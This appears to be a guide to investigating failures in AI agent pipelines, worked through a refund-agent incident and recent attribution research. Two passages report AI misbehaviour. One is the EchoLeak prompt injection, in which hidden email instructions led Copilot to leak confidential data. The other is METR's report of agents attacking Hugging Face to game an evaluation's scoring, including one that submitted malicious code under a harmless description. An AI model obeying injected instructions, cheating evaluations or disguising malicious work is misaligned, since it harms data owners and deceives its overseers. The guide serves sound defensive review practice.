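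Models are also poor critics of text that appears to be their own. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment with wrong claims in mathematics and logic. Models explicitly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when researchers moved it, word for word, from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. Reviewers who want a model to examine a trajectory should start a new session and present the log as someone else's work.

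Reviewers can also test an agent's explanation for its decision. Suppose the refund agent attributes a late approval to the customer's long history with the shop. The reviewers check whether the input included that history, then rerun the request several times with and without it. If the agent approves the refund equally often either way, the explanation is probably wrong.

### Rebuilding the runs and finding the origin

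The reviewers can trace a random sample of 30 refunds in full instead of all 225. They can expect the first error to have come at step 3 in about nine of them, and at each of the other steps in two or three. If they start with the largest losses or the angriest customers instead, the proportions could be quite different.

Reviewers first need to agree on what counts as the origin of the failure. The Villanova study used the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure, while Chen and colleagues used the point at which failure became inevitable. Under the second definition, if a later check was supposed to catch the error and missed it, the check is the decisive step. In the shoe refund, suppose the shop had a check before step 8 that compared return dates with the policy, and it missed the error. The first definition would place the origin at step 3 and the second at the check. The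 review should record both, because both need repair.

Even experts with complete logs disagree about which component and step caused a failure. In the first round of labelling by Chen and colleagues, the agreement score was 0.72 out of 1 for the component and 0.64 for the step. At the shop, two people should trace some of the same refunds independently and discuss any differences in their findings.

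The traces may point to step 3 and to the day someone shortened its prompt, but other things may have changed that day too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it. They would restore a saved state, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. The shop can run 20 late returns with the shortened prompt and the same 20 with the earlier one, using the same model and policy and switching off the new rule in the harness. If ten go wrong with the shortened prompt and none with the earlier one, the prompt is almost certainly the cause. If the prompts were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in 10,000.

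A restored state may differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each one five times. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in nine cases when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% did. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence, and saving it removed all the differences. The experiment didn't involve a model and the final results never differed, so the practical effect is unclear. Still, the finding is a good reason to compare a restored run with the original instead of with another copy. A run that uses a model on a provider's servers may be impossible to repeat exactly, which is why the shop needs groups of runs.

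### Why symptom labels mislead

Failures with the same name, such as "incorrect verification", can have different origins, so reviewers who stop at the name may miss where the error began. Wang and colleagues at Villanova labelled their 95 failed runs with MAST, a published list of failure types, and compared the labels with the origins of the errors. They classified each origin by the phase of the work, such as planning or checking, and by what the error corrupted first, such as the agent's notes or a message to another agent. Each of the ten labels that applied to at least five runs covered between 4 and 11 different origins.

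The label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs. The error began as a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. Telling the verifier to be more careful wouldn't fix all of these errors, because it needs the source to catch a fabricated fact and the user's original request to notice a garbled handoff.

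Human annotators can also blame an agent for an answer that the harness produced. A content filter had stopped 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When that Wang and colleagues searched, and the harness supplied the final answer in 25 of those 26. The annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, usually the web agent.

The web agent may well have made a mistake earlier in those runs, but it didn't write the answer. Reviewers can catch this type of fault before they read any reasoning by searching the log for error codes and checking that an agent wrote the final output.

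### How well software finds the faulty step

A shop with 225 wrong refunds might want a program to trace them to their causes. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two measures researchers usually use to score such programs. Step accuracy is how often the program identifies the exact step where the decisive mistake happened, and agent accuracy is how often it identifies the right agent. Identifying the agent is easier, since one agent may act many times in a run.

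*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the first work on Who&When, compared several ways of using a language model to find the agent and the step that caused a failure. Models that read the whole log at once were better at naming the agent. Models that read it step by step were better at naming the step, apparently because those reading the whole log had trouble finding one detail in a long text. But in the later tests by Chen and colleagues, which used complete logs and different models, the models found 28% of the steps when they read everything at once and only 17% when they read step by step.

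Some results from 2026 look far better, but they depend on the kind of failure. Researchers built Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs, by planting one error in each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known (*ReCast*, 2026). In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained and tested three programs on the text-only runs in Who&When Pro, and again on natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection.

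| Program | Right step, planted errors | Right step, natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| StepFinder | 73.3% | 11.0% |
| ASCon | 77.1% | 18.8% |
| RecordRoute | 88.5% | 27.1% |

RecordRoute compares the words and letter sequences in log entries and learns which entries tend to contain the error. Its success with planted errors may partly come from the way those errors are worded. It was also trained on thousands of planted failures but only about 200 natural ones, so the gap may narrow with more data. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% for the agent and 63.9% for the step in its own tests, also far above its score on natural failures.

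At best, Chen and colleagues' program identified the step responsible for a natural failure in 33% of cases and the agent responsible in 67%. It listed suspicious steps, then reran the system from those points to check its guesses. The program was also given the correct final answer, and without that answer it identified the step in 28% of cases.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) mainly reduced token use. Its program starts from the final result and traces handoffs and repeated figures backwards, so that the model reads the related steps in detail and only a brief outline of the rest. In four tests on Who&When and a collection of longer runs, it was two to three percentage points more accurate than the best of ten other methods and used 66–90% fewer tokens. Who&When includes the runs in which the harness wrote the answer, so a method can score a point on those runs for blaming the web agent.

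For the shop, a program that is right 30% of the time would have limited use. About 67 of the 225 refunds first went wrong at step 3. If the program's wrong guesses were spread evenly across the incorrect steps, it would pick step 3 about 32 times and each of the other steps about 21 times on average. It would probably pick step 3 most often, but the margin would be too small to confirm that errors most often began there. The program is better used to suggest which parts of a long log a person should read first.

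### GovAI's causal factors, applied to EchoLeak

Once reviewers know where an error entered, they have to explain what made it possible. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three types:

- System factors are the same in every run. They include training data and methods, the system prompt and the code around the model.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular case, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access or a web page with false information.
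- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent thinks like a person.

To find out which factors apply, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the tools. Ezell and colleagues show this with EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data to an attacker without any action by the user.

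| Type of factor | What public information suggests | What investigators still need |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software neither filtered out the hidden instructions nor stopped the data from leaving | The design of the defences and a record of changes, including Microsoft's patch |
| Contextual | An attacker could put instructions into an inbox that Copilot read | The exact email and the prompts that the software built from it |
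| Cognitive | Copilot took the hidden commands for a user's request, or recognised them and complied anyway | The model's reasoning and its outputs |

The two possibilities in the last row call for different repairs. Clearer marking of outside text might help if Copilot confused the commands with a user's request, but it would do little if Copilot recognised them and complied anyway. A block on sending confidential data to strangers would work in both cases, so an operator could install one before knowing which occurred.

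In the refund incident, the shortened prompt is a system factor and the late return a contextual one. The agent's cognitive error was to overlook the limit or to decide that it didn't apply. These three don't explain why somebody was able to put an untested prompt into service. Ezell and colleagues draw on an aviation method that has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation, but their own three types don't include a separate one for decisions made at those levels, so the shop should add one.

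### Why the checks failed, and what blameless means here

When a model made the error, a blameless review can stop too early, because blaming the model offends nobody. "The model misread the policy" is no more useful a finding than "operator error", since the shop can't discipline the model and, as a customer, can't retrain it. The reviewers have to name the human decisions on access, testing and deployment that let one misreading lead to a payment.

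They can find many of those decisions by asking whether each check ran, whether it had the evidence it needed, and whether anyone acted on the result. In the refund incident, the answers might look like this.

| Check | Why it didn't stop the errors | Change | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of new prompts | None existed, and one employee could deploy a prompt alone | The harness refuses a new prompt until it handles 149 late returns without a wrong approval | Engineering lead |
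| Final check | It ran after the payment | Keep the new date rule before step 8 and test it every month | Engineering lead |
| Count of flagged runs | About 2,000 flags came in over ten days instead of the usual 1,650, but nobody charted them | A daily chart with an alarm | Refunds manager |
| Outcome audit | Errors from the other nine steps hid the increase | A separate daily audit of step 3 | Head of audit |

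The row on flagged runs is the most uncomfortable because staff corrected about 370 more refunds than usual without asking why there were so many. The agents in the Villanova study similarly ignored evidence in their own logs.

In a small company, everyone will know who shortened the prompt, so the review should explain what that person knew at the time. Perhaps the shorter version was cheaper and gave the right answer in the five examples they tried, none of which was a late return. Most colleagues would have deployed it too, so reviewers should ask why the shop allowed a change to be deployed after testing only five examples. A blameless review can still name the role responsible for a decision, and it has to name an owner for every change.

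Sometimes the model is at fault, for example when a provider's update makes it worse at reading dates. The shop should then send the provider its evidence. "Improve the model" is still a poor entry in the list of changes, because nobody at the shop can do it. The shop can instead change models, remove the step or watch it more closely.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting information about incidents doesn't reduce risk by itself. Each change therefore needs a deadline and a test. To test the prompt gate, an engineer can submit the old shortened prompt in a test environment and check whether the harness rejects it.

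### METR's investigation as an outside review

Staff who built and approved a pipeline may overlook their own part in its failure, so an outside reviewer should examine any serious incident. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face illustrates what such a reviewer can achieve when a company sets the terms.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI set the period, agreed on seven questions with them and could remove non-public information from the report.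 The report states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The investigators established that about 700 of some 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. They also found that impossible tasks encouraged this behaviour, because agents given them went looking for ways to cheat. According to the benchmark's creators, 30–40% of its tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way.

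The additional visits made a large difference. OpenAI's first selection contained about 285 transcripts, chosen because they showed signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. METR learned only then that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name. METR also traced 100 random messages to their senders and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. An outside reviewer should always check coverage in a similar way, because the company under review has usually chosen the data.

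The transcripts were too long to read, so METR left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of them missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were examining. In one case, when an attacking agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless description to a private Hugging Face repository, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific case of lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. A reviewer who needs a model for this work should use one that wasn't involved in the incident, and read some randomly chosen passages as well as those the model picks out.

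The investigation's largest gaps come from its scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's response and planned repairs were adequate. It therefore provides good evidence about the agents' conduct but almost none about the company's decisions, which a review most needs to examine. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some judgements in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including root causes in training, could take weeks or months.

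An ordinary operator can get more from an outside reviewer at much lower cost. The shop could let an auditor search the logs directly, choose the sample, interview the people who approved the prompt and list anything the shop withheld. With 30 refunds of ten steps each, one person could read all 300 steps.

### A review template

The template below keeps the usual contents of a Google postmortem and marks the fields added for agent pipelines. If the team can't fill in a field, it should write down why and assign someone to change the logging.

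| Field | Entry for the refund incident | In an ordinary IT template? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and impact | 225 unflagged wrong refunds in ten days, 193 of them with a wrong payment or decision | Yes |
| Timeline | Prompt change, first report, declaration, hold on payments, restart | Yes |
| Versions | Model, prompt, harness, settings and policy text, before and after the change | Partly |
| Runs examined | 30 of the 225, chosen at random | No |
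| Origin and symptom | Wrong approval at step 3, found by staff after payment | No |
| Path of the error | Approval, amount, payment instruction, payment, email, and any later run that read a wrong record | No |
| Evidence that nobody used | The return date in the order record, and 370 extra flags | No |
| Permissions | The agent used only the tools and accounts on its list | No |
| Agent's explanation | Quoted as a lead, with the test that supported or refuted it | No |
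| Harness and provider faults | None found, and an agent wrote every final output examined | No |
| Test of the cause | 10 of 20 late returns wrong with the shortened prompt, 0 of 20 with the earlier one | No |
| Outside effects | Each case corrected, written off or unresolved, with a named employee for the unresolved ones | Partly |
| Human decisions | One employee could deploy a prompt without a test | Partly |
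| Missing evidence | Records that nobody kept, and the date on which the remaining logs expire | No |
| Changes | Owner, deadline and a test that the change works | Partly |
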